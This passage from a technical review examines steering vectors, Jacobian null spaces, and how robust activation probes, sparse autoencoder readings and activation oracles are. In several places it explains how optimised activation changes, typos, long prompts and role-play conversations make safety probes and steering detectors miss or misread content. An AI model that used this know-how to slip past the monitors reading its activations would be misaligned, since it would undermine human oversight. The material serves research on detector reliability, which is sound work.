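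J may not have a null space. Gemma 2-2B has 2,304 numbers in each activation and about 256,000 possible tokens, so J has far more rows than columns and could in principle map every direction to a change in the output. The dimensions of J guarantee a null space only when the behaviour test measures fewer quantities than the activation has numbers. For example, a test that compares ten token scores on each of 100 prompts imposes at most 1,000 conditions, so all vectors in a subspace of at least 1,304 dimensions would pass it to first order. For the complete output, researchers have to measure how close Jn comes to zero.

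### How many directions matter

The singular values of J measure how strongly it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. Directions with a singular value of zero are null directions, and those with small singular values have little effect. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that the singular values fall off rapidly for a Jacobian from layer 12 of Gemma 2-2B to its final layer, averaged over many prompts. A small number of directions therefore account for most of the effect.

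Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, calculated exact Jacobians for each layer of three models on 1,000 passages of text. They multiplied the layers' Jacobians together to see how a change at one layer reaches the end of the residual stream, and summarised the result by its effective rank,

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σσ²,

where the σᵢ are the singular values. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all the layers together. In another model, OLMo 3 7B, the figure for all layers was about 326 before training and 42 afterwards, so the concentration is largely learned.

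They conclude that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 directions survive from start to finish, but effective rank does not show this. A Jacobian with singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 has an effective rank of 1.18, yet none of its four directions is null. A vector along one of the weaker directions has a tenth of the effect of an equally long vector along the strongest, so making it ten times longer gives it an effect of the same size.

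*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) gives a very different estimate of the effective rank at layer 12 of Gemma 2-2B, about 1,990 out of 2,304, or 86%. Sarkar and Deka counted how many sparse autoencoder features influence the output as the autoencoder grows, then extrapolated to the point where the count would level off, rather than computing the Jacobian. The 95% interval runs from 545 to 5,130, well above the maximum possible rank of 2,304, and a second measure of concentration on the same scores gave about 280. They describe the 1,990 as an order-of-magnitude figure.

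Part of the disagreement comes from averaging over prompts. Under Sarkar and Deka's definition, a direction is null for a pool of prompts only if it is null for every prompt in the pool. Shafran and Geva's much lower count, 23 to 47, was for one context at a time. None of these studies establishes an exact null space, but the direct measurements show that many directions have much less effect than others. That is enough for a search that tolerates a small change in behaviour.

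Checking a particular vector doesn't require knowing the rank. Shafran and Geva compute Jv with a Jacobian–vector product, a form of automatic differentiation that gives the first-order change in every token score without building J. Applying the same calculation to the difference between two vectors shows whether they should act alike on a given prompt.

### Where the linear approximation ends

The next term in the expansion grows with the square of the steering strength:

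o(h + αv) = o(h) + αJv + ½α²q(v) + …,

where q(v) collects the second derivatives along v. A vector with Jn = 0 can still change this term. Suppose v raises some token's score by α, and adding n contributes a further 0.05α². At α = 1 the vectors v and v + n differ in effect by 5%, and at α = 10 they differ by 50%.

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, derive a related formula for the curvature of a loss with respect to the steering vector:

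H = α² × average over prompts of (JᵀFJ + R).

The matrix F = diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the list of token probabilities, measures how changes in the scores affect the probabilities. R depends on how J changes as the activation moves. Azizi and colleagues expect JᵀFJ to dominate in general. For a null vector, however, JᵀFJ contributes nothing, so any remaining curvature comes from R. A search confined to the null space at one activation therefore relies on J staying roughly constant as the activation moves.

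It seems to stay roughly constant over moderate distances. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, assumed that a linear approximation to one layer has an error of at most ½L‖δ‖², where δ is the displacement. They estimated L from sample runs of Gemma 2-2B, and the error bound they derived from it held at every layer in ten test runs. This result supports the quadratic form near ordinary activations but does not establish a strength below which every null vector is harmless.

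J also varies from prompt to prompt. Skifstad and colleagues compared the Jacobians of single layers on pairs of prompts and scored the overlap between their strongest directions from 0 to 1. Unrelated prompts scored up to about 0.8 in early and late layers and less in between. Even prompts about the same concept scored only about 0.5 in the middle layers, where researchers most often steer. These scores are only indirect evidence that null spaces differ between prompts, because they compare the directions in which a layer's output moves rather than the input directions that have no effect.

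### Why small changes are enough

The null space gives a search room to move, and the number of dimensions makes small movements effective. Suppose a searcher may change each number in an activation by at most ε. The largest possible increase in a linear score comes from moving every number by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, as FGSM does:

largest increase = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

With 1,024 weights of size 0.03 and ε = 0.1, the score rises by 0.1 × 1,024 × 0.03 = 3.07. This takes a score of −2.94 (a probability of 0.05) to 0.13 (a probability of about 0.53). If the numbers in the activation are typically about 1 in size, the activation has a length of about 32 and the change to it has a length of 3.2, enough to turn it by about 6°.

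Random changes of the same size barely affect the score. If each number moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the shift in the score has a standard deviation of only 0.1 × 0.03 × √1,024 = 0.096. A shift of that size would raise the probability from 0.05 to about 0.055. The optimised change shifts the score 32 times as much, and this ratio grows with the square root of the dimension. A detector can therefore be stable under random noise and still be easy to mislead with an optimised change.

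The calculation holds the size of each weight fixed, which overstates the effect of dimension if probes with more dimensions have smaller weights. If the length of w is instead fixed at 0.96, as in this example, and all weights are equal, the largest increase is 0.96ε√d. Going from 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions then doubles it to 6.1 instead of quadrupling it.

On a single prompt, the searcher loses little by keeping the model's behaviour unchanged. If w had no particular relation to the model's sensitive directions, ruling out 47 directions in 4,096 dimensions would leave √(1 − 47/4,096), or 99.4%, of w's length. Probes are not random, but Shafran and Geva's averages imply that the model is only about 1.5 times as sensitive to probe directions as to random ones, so most of w should still be available.

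Each additional prompt can add conditions, as in the three-dimensional example. If 88 prompts each had 47 sensitive directions and no two prompts shared any, they would cover all 4,096 dimensions, and no two different vectors could have exactly the same effect. In practice the directions overlap, so covering the space would take more prompts. A search can also accept vectors whose effects differ slightly.

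### What counts as a low cosine

Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If we rotate the space so that one of two random unit vectors lies along the first axis, the cosine of the angle between them is the other vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's d coordinates sum to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/d. By symmetry the cosine has mean zero, so its standard deviation is 1/√d.

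In the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 0.017, and about 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.033 and 0.033. Most cosines in the oracle experiment were no higher than 0.05, which is three standard deviations from zero, and the gender vector's 0.08 is almost five. A cosine well above chance can still be small in absolute terms. At 0.08, only 0.6% of a vector's squared length lies along the other.

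Vectors built from activations need a different baseline, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If two such vectors were spread evenly over only 59 directions, their cosine would have a standard deviation of 0.13 by chance. The fairest comparison is with vectors built the same way for unrelated concepts.

The cosine between two vectors does not show whether they act alike. Azizi and colleagues removed the 15 directions of highest curvature from contrastive vectors for several behaviours in three models. This removed 1% to 5% of the squared length and left a cosine of at least 0.974 with the original vectors. Yet in Llama 3.1 8B it cut the KL divergence between steered and unsteered outputs by a factor of three to four. At one layer of Mistral 7B, it raised the sentiment of steered text from 0.67 to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1.

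Azizi and colleagues also conclude that the removed part accounts for essentially all of the Llama vector's KL divergence, because steering with that part alone produced almost the same divergence. However, they first rescaled the part to a standard length. If that was the full vector's length, as it was for their other comparison vectors, they made the part about six times longer than it was in the original vector. The removal result is better evidence because it does not depend on this rescaling.

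### Are steering vectors identifiable?

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) call a steering vector identifiable if no other vector, apart from its multiples, has the same effects on the output. They prove that, under the linear approximation, no steering vector v is identifiable if J has a null space, because adding any vector n in the null space to v leaves its effects unchanged. They use this result to argue against the common practice of treating a vector that steers a model towards formality as the model's representation of formality.

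They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Each vector was the mean difference over 50 pairs of prompts, and they added it at the middle layer. Classifiers then scored the generated text for the trait. They mainly compared steering with v to steering with v + v⊥, where v⊥ is a random vector perpendicular to v.

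They report differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two means divided by the spread of the scores, and treat anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait and 100 test prompts, the average d was about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. That is close to the 0.11 expected by chance between two sets of 100 independent scores from the same distribution. The scores for v and v + v⊥ also stayed close at strengths up to 3. In a larger sample of 50 random directions, average differences for the ten combinations of model and trait ranged from 0.08 to 0.29. Sentiment in both models and politeness in Llama were above the 0.2 threshold.

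The differences were much larger in one experiment, in which Venkatesh and Kurapath compared the vectors on three sets of prompts. On prompts like those used to build v, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to noisier classifier scores for those traits. That explanation does not work as it stands, because d is calculated by dividing by the spread of the scores, so noise that widens the spread should make d smaller.

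#### The rank of 57

Venkatesh and Kurapath report an effective rank of 57 for Llama's 4,096 dimensions to show that the null space is large. They measured this at a layer a quarter of the way through the model, and the rank at the layer they steered was 59. They put the null space at 94.3% of the dimensions, although a rank of 57 would leave 98.6%.

The larger problem is that these ranks do not describe J. Venkatesh and Kurapath collected activations on 200 prompts, computed their covariance matrix and counted the singular values above 0.01. That number measures how many directions the activations vary in, not how many affect the output. Changing an activation along a direction with no variance in the sample could still change the output. Also, if each prompt contributed one activation, the covariance matrix could have a rank of at most 199 for any model.

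Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the two null spaces coincide, and Azizi and colleagues' results suggest that they need not. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average cosine between the 15 directions in which activations varied most and the 15 with the highest curvature was 0.077, about the same as between two random sets. The covariance rank is therefore poor evidence about the rank of J.

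#### The size of the added vector

In the main test, v⊥ had length 1. Venkatesh and Kurapath do not give the length of v, which was an unnormalised difference between activations. If v had length 10, adding v⊥ would turn it by only 6°, and the cosine between v and v + v⊥ would be 0.995. Similar behaviour would then be unsurprising even if J had no null space. If v had length 1, adding v⊥ would turn it by 45°, and similar behaviour would be much stronger evidence that J has a null space.

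A separate test used perpendicular vectors (v⊥) as long as v and compared next-token scores. Adding v⊥ to v moved the scores 85% to 105% as far as adding v to the unsteered model did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as far in Llama. A vector in the null space would not have moved the scores at all, so these results count against the claim that random perpendicular vectors lie mostly in the null space.

Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasise that adding v⊥ to v changed the scores less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length did. In Qwen, the first change was 0.67 to 0.73 times the second. The vectors v and v + v⊥ are one length of v apart, while v and a random replacement are √2 lengths apart. If the change in scores were proportional to distance, the ratio would therefore be 1/√2, or 0.71, which is about what Qwen showed. Llama's ratios, from 0.47 to 0.68, are all lower, so there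 the perpendicular vectors may have had less effect than their length suggests.

These distances do not prove that the text would differ, because they weight every change in the scores equally, including changes to very unlikely tokens and shifts that raise all scores together. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that the changes from v⊥ are diffuse and do not push any trait in a consistent direction. This is plausible, but it differs from the null-space explanation because it means that v⊥ changes the output in ways a formality classifier does not measure.

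#### Equivalent or equally weak?

Two vectors also look equivalent if neither has much effect. The tables of effect sizes cannot rule this out, because they compare steered models only with each other, not with the unsteered model. Venkatesh and Kurapath also replaced v with the first principal component of the activations, the direction of greatest variance, and the result makes this a serious possibility. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet no difference in the trait scores exceeded d = 0.26.

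They consider the Llama sentiment vectors the most striking case, with a cosine of −0.54 and a d of 0.19. To first order, these vectors could have the same substantial effect only if the part of the principal component perpendicular to v were about 1.8 times as effective as v per unit length. The perpendicular part would have to cancel the opposing effect of the part along −v and also supply the whole effect.

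The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary. If one sign made the text more positive by the same amount as v, the opposite sign, which is an equally valid result of the method, would make it more negative. A close match on all five traits in both models would require the correct sign in all ten cases. A simpler explanation is that neither vector changed the score much in many of these cases.

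These objections do not affect the theorem, which applies only if J has a null space. The experiments do not show that one exists or how large it is. Dunefsky's code vectors are better evidence that different vectors can have the same effect, because he compared them with an unsteered model. However, the vectors produced the same general tendency but not identical outputs.

### Models trained to notice steering

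If many vectors can produce the same effect, a detector that has learned to recognise one kind may miss the others. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) give the most direct evidence on this in *Steering Awareness*. They fine-tuned seven chat models to report whether someone had added a vector to their activations and, if so, to name its concept. The steered model is therefore also the detector, and it answers a question such as "Do you detect any injected thoughts?"

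They built a contrastive vector for each of 500 concepts by taking the activation for the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracting the average activation for 152 everyday words. They added each vector at the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the model. In half of the detection examples, the correct answer named the added concept. In another quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the one they had added. In the remaining quarter, they added either random noise or no vector, and the correct answer was that nothing was there.

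After fine-tuning, Qwen 2.5 32B detected the vector 95.5% of the time on 121 new concepts and named its concept 71.2% of the time. The corresponding rates were 90.8% and 78.2% for Gemma 2 9B, and 43.3% and 29.1% for Llama 3 8B. Before fine-tuning, no model detected more than 8.1% of the vectors. None of the fine-tuned models reported a vector in the main control trials, which had none. Detection depended sharply on the vector's strength. In Gemma, it rose from 0% at a strength of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

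Fonseca Rivera and Africa then made vectors for the same concepts in other ways and scaled them to the length of the contrastive vectors.

| Method | Cosine with contrastive vector | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, as in training | 1.000 | 89% |
| Difference of geometric medians | 0.937 | 96% |
| Difference of cluster centres | 0.913 | 96% |
| Probe: logistic regression | 0.856 | 91% |
| Probe: support vector machine | 0.799 | 89% |
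| Probe: ridge regression | 0.699 | 64% |
| Principal component | 0.287 | 1% |
| Independent component | 0.287 | 3% |
| Linear discriminant | 0.241 | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.002 | 0% |

Detection works for vectors close to the contrastive one and almost always fails for the rest. Fonseca Rivera and Africa place the boundary at a cosine similarity of about 0.6, but they tested nothing between 0.287 and 0.699, so it could lie anywhere in that gap. The 0% detection rate for random directions is partly due to training, which taught the models to answer "no" to random noise. The results for principal and independent components are more informative because the models saw no examples of either kind in training.

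#### What the detector weighs

Fonseca Rivera and Africa explain the pattern with a standard result from statistics. If ordinary activations follow a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, the best way to detect an added vector v is to calculate

s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)

and compare it with a threshold. This is a linear detector with weights w = Σ⁻¹v. A linear probe fitted to the same data would ideally arrive at the same direction.

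Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives extra weight to directions in which ordinary activations hardly vary, because a change there is more unusual. Suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1, and v = (2, 0.1). The weights are then (0.5, 10), and adding v raises the score by 0.5 × 2 + 10 × 0.1 = 2. Subtracting 0.2 from the second number of v cancels this rise, although the edit is a tenth as long as v. If the output depends only on the first number, the edited vector steers exactly as v does, but the detector misses it.

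An optimal detector can therefore be easy to mislead, because it is optimal for distinguishing v from ordinary variation and its formula does not include J. Azizi and colleagues found a low average cosine between high-variance and high-curvature directions, which suggests that a direction's variance is a poor predictor of whether it affects the output.

The results in the table only partly fit this theory. The principal component lies where activations vary most, so a detector of this kind should give it little weight. For a given length, Σ⁻¹v raises s the most, and linear discriminant analysis is meant to find that vector. It should therefore have been the easiest to detect, but the models detected it only 9% of the time. Fonseca Rivera and Africa used 17 prompts per concept for this method, far too few to estimate a covariance in thousands of dimensions reliably, so their discriminant vectors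 may have been poor approximations. The fine-tuned models may also have learned something closer to a plain comparison with contrastive vectors.

In Gemma 2 9B, the activation changes caused by different concept vectors turn towards a common direction as they pass through the later layers. Their average cosine similarity with that direction rises from about 0.2 where the vector is added to 0.75 at the last layer. A single linear map plus a constant, fitted on 140 concepts, predicted the final change for 28 others with a cosine similarity of 0.85. Adding the predicted change directly at the last layer gave almost the same probability of a detection report as ordinary steering (0.503 against 0.502). Adding the original concept vector there gave 0.326, close to the 0.309 for noise.

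Vectors that this map does not turn towards the common direction would go unreported. They could still change the model's other answers, because those answers depend on different outputs and prompts. Learning to report steering did not help the models resist it. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions, the fine-tuned versions gave the intended wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. At high strengths, the original models often produced incoherent text instead.

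#### Detectors trained only on contrastive vectors

A detector whose positive examples are all contrastive vectors can learn either "this concept is present" or "this resembles a contrastive vector for the concept", because its training data fit both rules. Testing on the 121 new concepts doesn't show which rule it learned, since their vectors came from the same recipe. High accuracy on them shows that the detector generalises across concepts. Vectors from other extraction methods test whether it also generalises across ways of producing the same concept, and the fine-tuned models did well on these only when they were nearly identical to the contrastive vectors.

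Fonseca Rivera and Africa did not test whether the undetected vectors steer the model, so these vectors should not yet be counted as missed effects. If a principal component has no effect on the text, a detector that reports "no injection" is wrong about the intervention but has not missed a relevant concept. Measuring the steering effect of all ten kinds of vector would show which of the undetected ones are missed effects.

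One-shot vectors like Dunefsky and Cohan's would be a harder test. The ordinary bird vector is another candidate, since it was nearly perpendicular to its contrastive counterpart. If the pattern in the table held for that vector, a detector trained like these models would detect nothing while the model listed birds.

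## Do readings also fail on ordinary inputs?

Nearly all the failures described so far came from activations that somebody set directly. One objection is that no text would produce these activations, so a detector can misread them and still be reliable in practice. This assumes that readings are reliable on real inputs and that text cannot produce the activations that steering and optimisation create. Researchers have tested the first assumption with changes ranging from rounding errors to words chosen by a search. There is now some evidence on the second.

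### Rounding errors

The same model can produce slightly different activations for the same text, depending on how the computer runs it. The computer rounds numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order in which the hardware adds the terms. That order can change with the number of prompts the hardware processes together (the batch size).

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested whether batch size and numerical precision affect probes in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The 768 probes either classified the sentiment of film reviews or detected spam text messages. Khatri trained each probe under one configuration, then tested it with batches of 4, 8 and 16 prompts and with 32-bit and 16-bit numbers. For probes that read the end of the prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts changed between configurations, and accuracy never changed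 by more than 0.47 percentage points. With 32-bit numbers, varying only the batch size changed none of 201,960 verdicts.

In bfloat16, the less precise of the two 16-bit formats, rounding errors from changing the batch size moved a typical activation by 0.5% to 1.3% of its length, depending on the model. In the earlier example with 1,024 weights, an optimised change of 1% would shift the probe's score by 0.31, but a random one would typically shift it by only 0.01. Rounding errors have no consistent direction, so they act like the random change. They also tended to be largest where activations vary most, so the probes were not stable just because they read only unaffected directions.

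Rounding mattered more once the models began generating text. Changing the batch size in bfloat16 changed the first generated token for 2.1% of inputs, and by the twentieth token a quarter of the paired runs had different tokens. Probe readings at the twentieth token changed in 12.9% of cases where the two texts had diverged, compared with 0.15% where they had not. The correct label depended only on the original review or message, so whenever two runs gave different readings, one was wrong. Accuracy changed by only 0.31 points even though 2.76% of all readings changed, because the changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancelled out.

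Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive than these because they are applied to harder cases, with thresholds that allow few false alarms. Still, rounding does not seem to be a serious problem for a probe run on a fixed text.

### Typing errors and rewording

Typos change the text but usually not what the writer wants. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found that hitting a neighbouring key rotated the activation at the altered token by an average of 43° to 56° in three models, while barely changing its length. Some of this rotation is expected, since the misspelling gives the model a different token. About ten tokens later, the rotation was less than 15% of its original size.

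Many probes read only the last token of the user's message, so errors near the end matter most. David and colleagues trained a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B to tell malicious requests from harmless ones, using clean messages from 29 datasets. They then added about three small errors to each message, such as a mistyped letter, a stray capital or the wrong punctuation mark. With the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate, the probe's detection rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925, so it would hardly have revealed the problem on its own.

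Which tokens a probe read mattered more than the type of classifier. A small neural network reading the same token lost 12.5 points, about as much as the linear probe, while probes that combined every token in the message lost at most 0.5. When about half the words contained typos, however, one probe that averaged over the whole message lost 16.8 points, compared with 6.9 for the probe that read only the last token.

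The models mostly understood the misspelt messages. A language model judge compared three models' responses to clean and misspelt versions of a separate set of 100 prompts. It rated the request as understood in the same way in 94.6% of pairs, including pairs with typos in half the words. The answers were less stable, with 82% to 96% equivalent in substance under the milder errors, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. The probe's misses therefore look like missed effects, but the two tests used different prompts, so they do not show how often the probe missed a message that the model understood.

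Because the disturbance fades, the proposed remedy is to read the activation later. The system adds a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, reads the activation at the end of that text, and removes the text before the model answers. A probe trained at this later position detected 99.3% of clean malicious messages and 98.7% of misspelt ones. A probe trained on misspelt messages at the original position detected only 93.8% of the misspelt test messages.

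A bad reading on unusual text can come from the model's representations rather than the probe. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements with typos, extra punctuation, unusual word order or translation into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered version, so each probe was tested on the kind of text it was trained on. The probes still separated true from false less well as the text became less like ordinary English. Translation was particularly harmful, even though the models assigned the translated statements no lower probability than the originals. Negating the statements did not hurt the probes that were small neural networks.

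When Haller and colleagues asked the models directly whether the statements were true, the answers got worse along with the readings. This is different from a false reading or a missed effect. The researchers acknowledge that heavy punctuation noise is rare in real use, but French and Spanish inputs are not rare.

A fixed direction can fail on much milder changes, such as paraphrasing. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a direction for honesty separated answers to the original questions almost perfectly. On paraphrases of 106 held-out questions, its AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.59, hardly better than guessing. The models had been fine-tuned on wrong answers, so the result may not carry over to models without that training.

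### Long prompts and long conversations

David and colleagues found that switching to a new data source hurt probe performance more than typos did. When they tested five kinds of probe on datasets left out of training, AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, before they added any typos.

Kramár and colleagues had a similar problem with the Gemini detectors. They trained most of their probes without any long prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. The harmful ones contained a request for help with a cyber-attack somewhere before, after or among large amounts of ordinary code. The results depended heavily on how each probe combined the scores of individual tokens:

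| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of linear scores | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average (attention) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest scores only | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest weighted average over any ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

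Averaging explains the first row. If a request has 100 tokens that score 4 each, and the surrounding code has 900 tokens that score −1 each, the average is −0.5, so the probe does not flag the request even though the highest score is 4. The activations did contain enough information to detect most of the attacks, since other designs trained without long prompts found nearly all of them.

Taking only the highest scores has the opposite weakness, because among a million harmless tokens a few are likely to score high by chance. A version with 20 scores per token instead of 10 raised a false alarm on 82% of long harmless prompts. Averaging over short windows and then taking the highest average largely avoids both problems. Training on long prompts worked about equally well, but raised the cost of training 22-fold.

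The ten-token window, which the researchers selected for further work, still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, although its training data included such conversations. Another design missed only 5% of these attacks but raised false alarms on 75% of harmless conversations about security. No probe was best on every test. The labels describe what the user asked for, not what Gemini did, so these errors show that the detectors failed at their task but not that their readings differed from Gemini's behaviour.

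A conversation can also reverse what a direction stands for. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe trained on Gemma 3 27B to tell factually correct yes-or-no answers from incorrect ones. When the questions followed a short exchange in which the user declared an "opposite day" and the assistant gave some reversed answers, the probe scored incorrect answers as more factual than correct ones.

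The researchers suspected that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so they added opposite-day examples to its training data. The new probe's scores for general science questions then stayed roughly the same throughout later conversations. Its scores for questions related to the conversation's topic still reversed, both in a conversation about whether the model was conscious and in one where the assistant came to describe itself as a god. Replaying these conversations was enough to cause the reversal, even though Gemma had not written them. A science fiction story presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

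The model's own answers can also change during such conversations. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the activations change because the model is playing a role that the conversation calls for. If so, the probe may agree with the model's behaviour and be wrong only about the facts, which would mean that it is mislabelled. They also found that steering along the same direction had very different effects at different points in a conversation. A contrastive vector that passes a behaviour test on an empty context may therefore fail it twenty messages later.

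### Changing a single word

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) searched for changes that would alter the reading, replacing or adding just one token in a short text. They aimed to move the reading either away from the original or towards the reading for an unrelated text, and targeted either the whole set of most active features or one chosen feature. They tested all four combinations on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B.

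In Gemma 2 9B, a single token replaced most of the active features, leaving 20% to 30% of the original set. When the search targeted an unrelated text, it nearly doubled the number of features the two texts shared. It could switch more than 60% of individually chosen features on or off, and about 90% when the goal was to switch them off. These figures are averages over every position in the text, so they do not depend on finding the most vulnerable word. The search consistently failed only at switching on the least active features, probably because many of them never activate on any text.

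Linear probes on the same activations were much more stable. Li and colleagues trained one for each combination of model and dataset to detect a broad property, such as positive sentiment or a business topic. The changed tokens raised the probes' miss rate by at most 4.5 percentage points. The models' short summaries of the texts also rarely reflected the new token. Most of the instability therefore came from how the autoencoder divides an activation into features, and the broad content remained readable from the activations.

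However, some of the changes in features may have been correct. Li and colleagues assume that a small edit changes the meaning only slightly, but replacing one word in ten can change it a lot, as adding "not" would. A feature for the replaced word should also switch off. The probes tested for only one broad property per dataset, so they could not distinguish these correct changes from real errors.

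Synonyms provide a fairer test. When another language model replaced one word with a synonym, the set of most active features kept 66% to 73% of its members, so someone who describes a text by listing its top features would get a noticeably different list after ordinary rewording. None of the individually chosen features switched on or off. Li and colleagues had chosen features with the highest or lowest activations, which are the furthest from switching, so this result does not apply to features with middling activations. They had to search for an input change that would switch off a strongly active feature.

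### Can text reach a steered state?

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) supports the objection's other claim with a proof that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt produces. A model with a limited context can receive only finitely many prompts, so prompts can produce only isolated points in a continuous activation space. Adding a vector to one of these points has zero probability of landing exactly on another. The argument builds on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), which shows that different prompts almost surely give different activations. The proof also covers random vectors and contrastive vectors computed from the model itself. Even a vector chosen to produce one exact match almost surely fails to match at the next token.

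The theorem is weaker than it sounds because it concerns exact equality and leaves open whether text can come close to a steered state. It applies even to a vector too short to have a measurable effect. By the same standard, Khatri's models could not reliably reproduce their own states, since the same prompt gave slightly different activations at different batch sizes. The proof also assumes exact numbers instead of the rounded ones computers use.

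Mishra and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how far steered activations are from those that prompts produce. In three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, they tried to reconstruct a prompt from its activations, token by token. The method recovered the prompt from ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When they instead accepted the closest token at each position, they usually recovered the original prompt, and the model responded to it as if there had been no steering. The method considers only prompts of the original length, so a longer text might come closer.

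They also tried longer texts, placing up to 64 examples of steered responses before the prompt. With 32 or more examples, one of the models began to respond as if steered. But its activations were further from the steered ones than they had been with no examples, so the text had produced similar behaviour through a different internal process.

In a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zurich, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) searched directly for inputs that nearly reproduce steered activations. Akar built a contrastive vector for answering in German from German and English versions of the same questions and answers. The target was the activations just before the answer, at four layers, with this vector added. Akar then searched for 20 tokens that, appended to an English question, would bring the activations close to the target without steering.

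The texts reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. In Gemma 2 2B, the vector produced German answers to 27 of 30 questions and the texts to 26. In three other models, the texts worked on 29 or 30 questions. A single text optimised on 20 questions also worked on 73% to 97% of 30 new ones, depending on the model.

A German answer does not prove that the text recreated the steered activations. Asking for German can also produce one, and by the null-space argument, different activations can lead to the same output. Akar's distance measurements are another reason for caution. In the runs that used one text for many questions, the distance to the target fell for about 100 steps and then levelled off. In one variant, a language model rewrote Gemma's text as readable prose halfway through the search. The rewriting raised the text's success on new questions from 73% to 97% but left the final distance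 about the same, so something other than closeness to the target must explain the improvement.

Akar also ran the comparison in reverse. He measured how the texts had shifted Gemma's activations, averaged the shifts over the 30 questions and used the average as a steering vector. When he doubled the vector's length, Gemma answered in German 80% of the time. This is better evidence than the answers alone, because it shows that the texts moved the activations in a direction that causes German answers. But that direction may not be the one Akar started with, and a plain request for German might yield a vector that works just as well.

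Neither study tested whether text can produce activations near a vector optimised to mislead a detector, such as those that misled an oracle. There is less reason to expect that it can, because an optimiser can use directions in which ordinary activations hardly vary.

### Which failures need an optimiser

Detectors are not reliable on text, so the objection rests on a false assumption. Typos, long prompts and role-play all caused probes to fail without anyone searching for a failure. Many of these errors came from the token a probe read, the way it combined scores or the range of its training data, and changing the design or the data removed a good part of them. They are therefore not simply milder versions of the errors found by optimisation. They are strong evidence about how a detector will perform in use, but weaker evidence about whether it reads something the model does not act on.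 The typo study comes closest to showing that, but it did not measure the probe's output and the model's behaviour on the same messages.

None of these changes to text produced a confident false reading of a chosen concept, of the kind the oracle gave for the constrained bird vector. So far, only an optimiser with direct access to the activations has done so.

The objection has some force for a monitor that reads only activations produced by text, because it will never be given a vector on its own. It has little force for a researcher who gives an oracle a vector alone or checks a model while steering it.

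## What detectors that answer in words report besides the concept

A linear probe's reading is a weighted sum, so a researcher can see which parts of the activation produced it. An activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder produces a sentence, whose source is much harder to trace. An oracle may report birds because the activation will lead the model to write about birds, or only because the word "bird" appeared a few tokens earlier. An oracle can also learn in training to omit a concept, and a description can score highly without being true.

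### Answers taken from nearby text

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* uses the term "text inversion" for answers that paraphrase the words around an activation. Training encourages such answers, since more than half of Karvonen and colleagues' training examples ask for nearby words. If a passage mentions modular arithmetic and the oracle answers that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic, the answer may well be right, but anyone could have guessed it from the passage.

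More training on reproducing text can make an oracle ignore the question it is asked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 by training them first to reproduce the text before an activation and then to answer questions. In one test, the oracles that had seen two or three million examples of the first task tried to reproduce the preceding text instead of answering.

An evaluation can rule out text inversion only if its questions can't be answered from the nearby words. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a post about the same experiments, describes three such tests on Qwen3-32B, using activations from halfway through the model.

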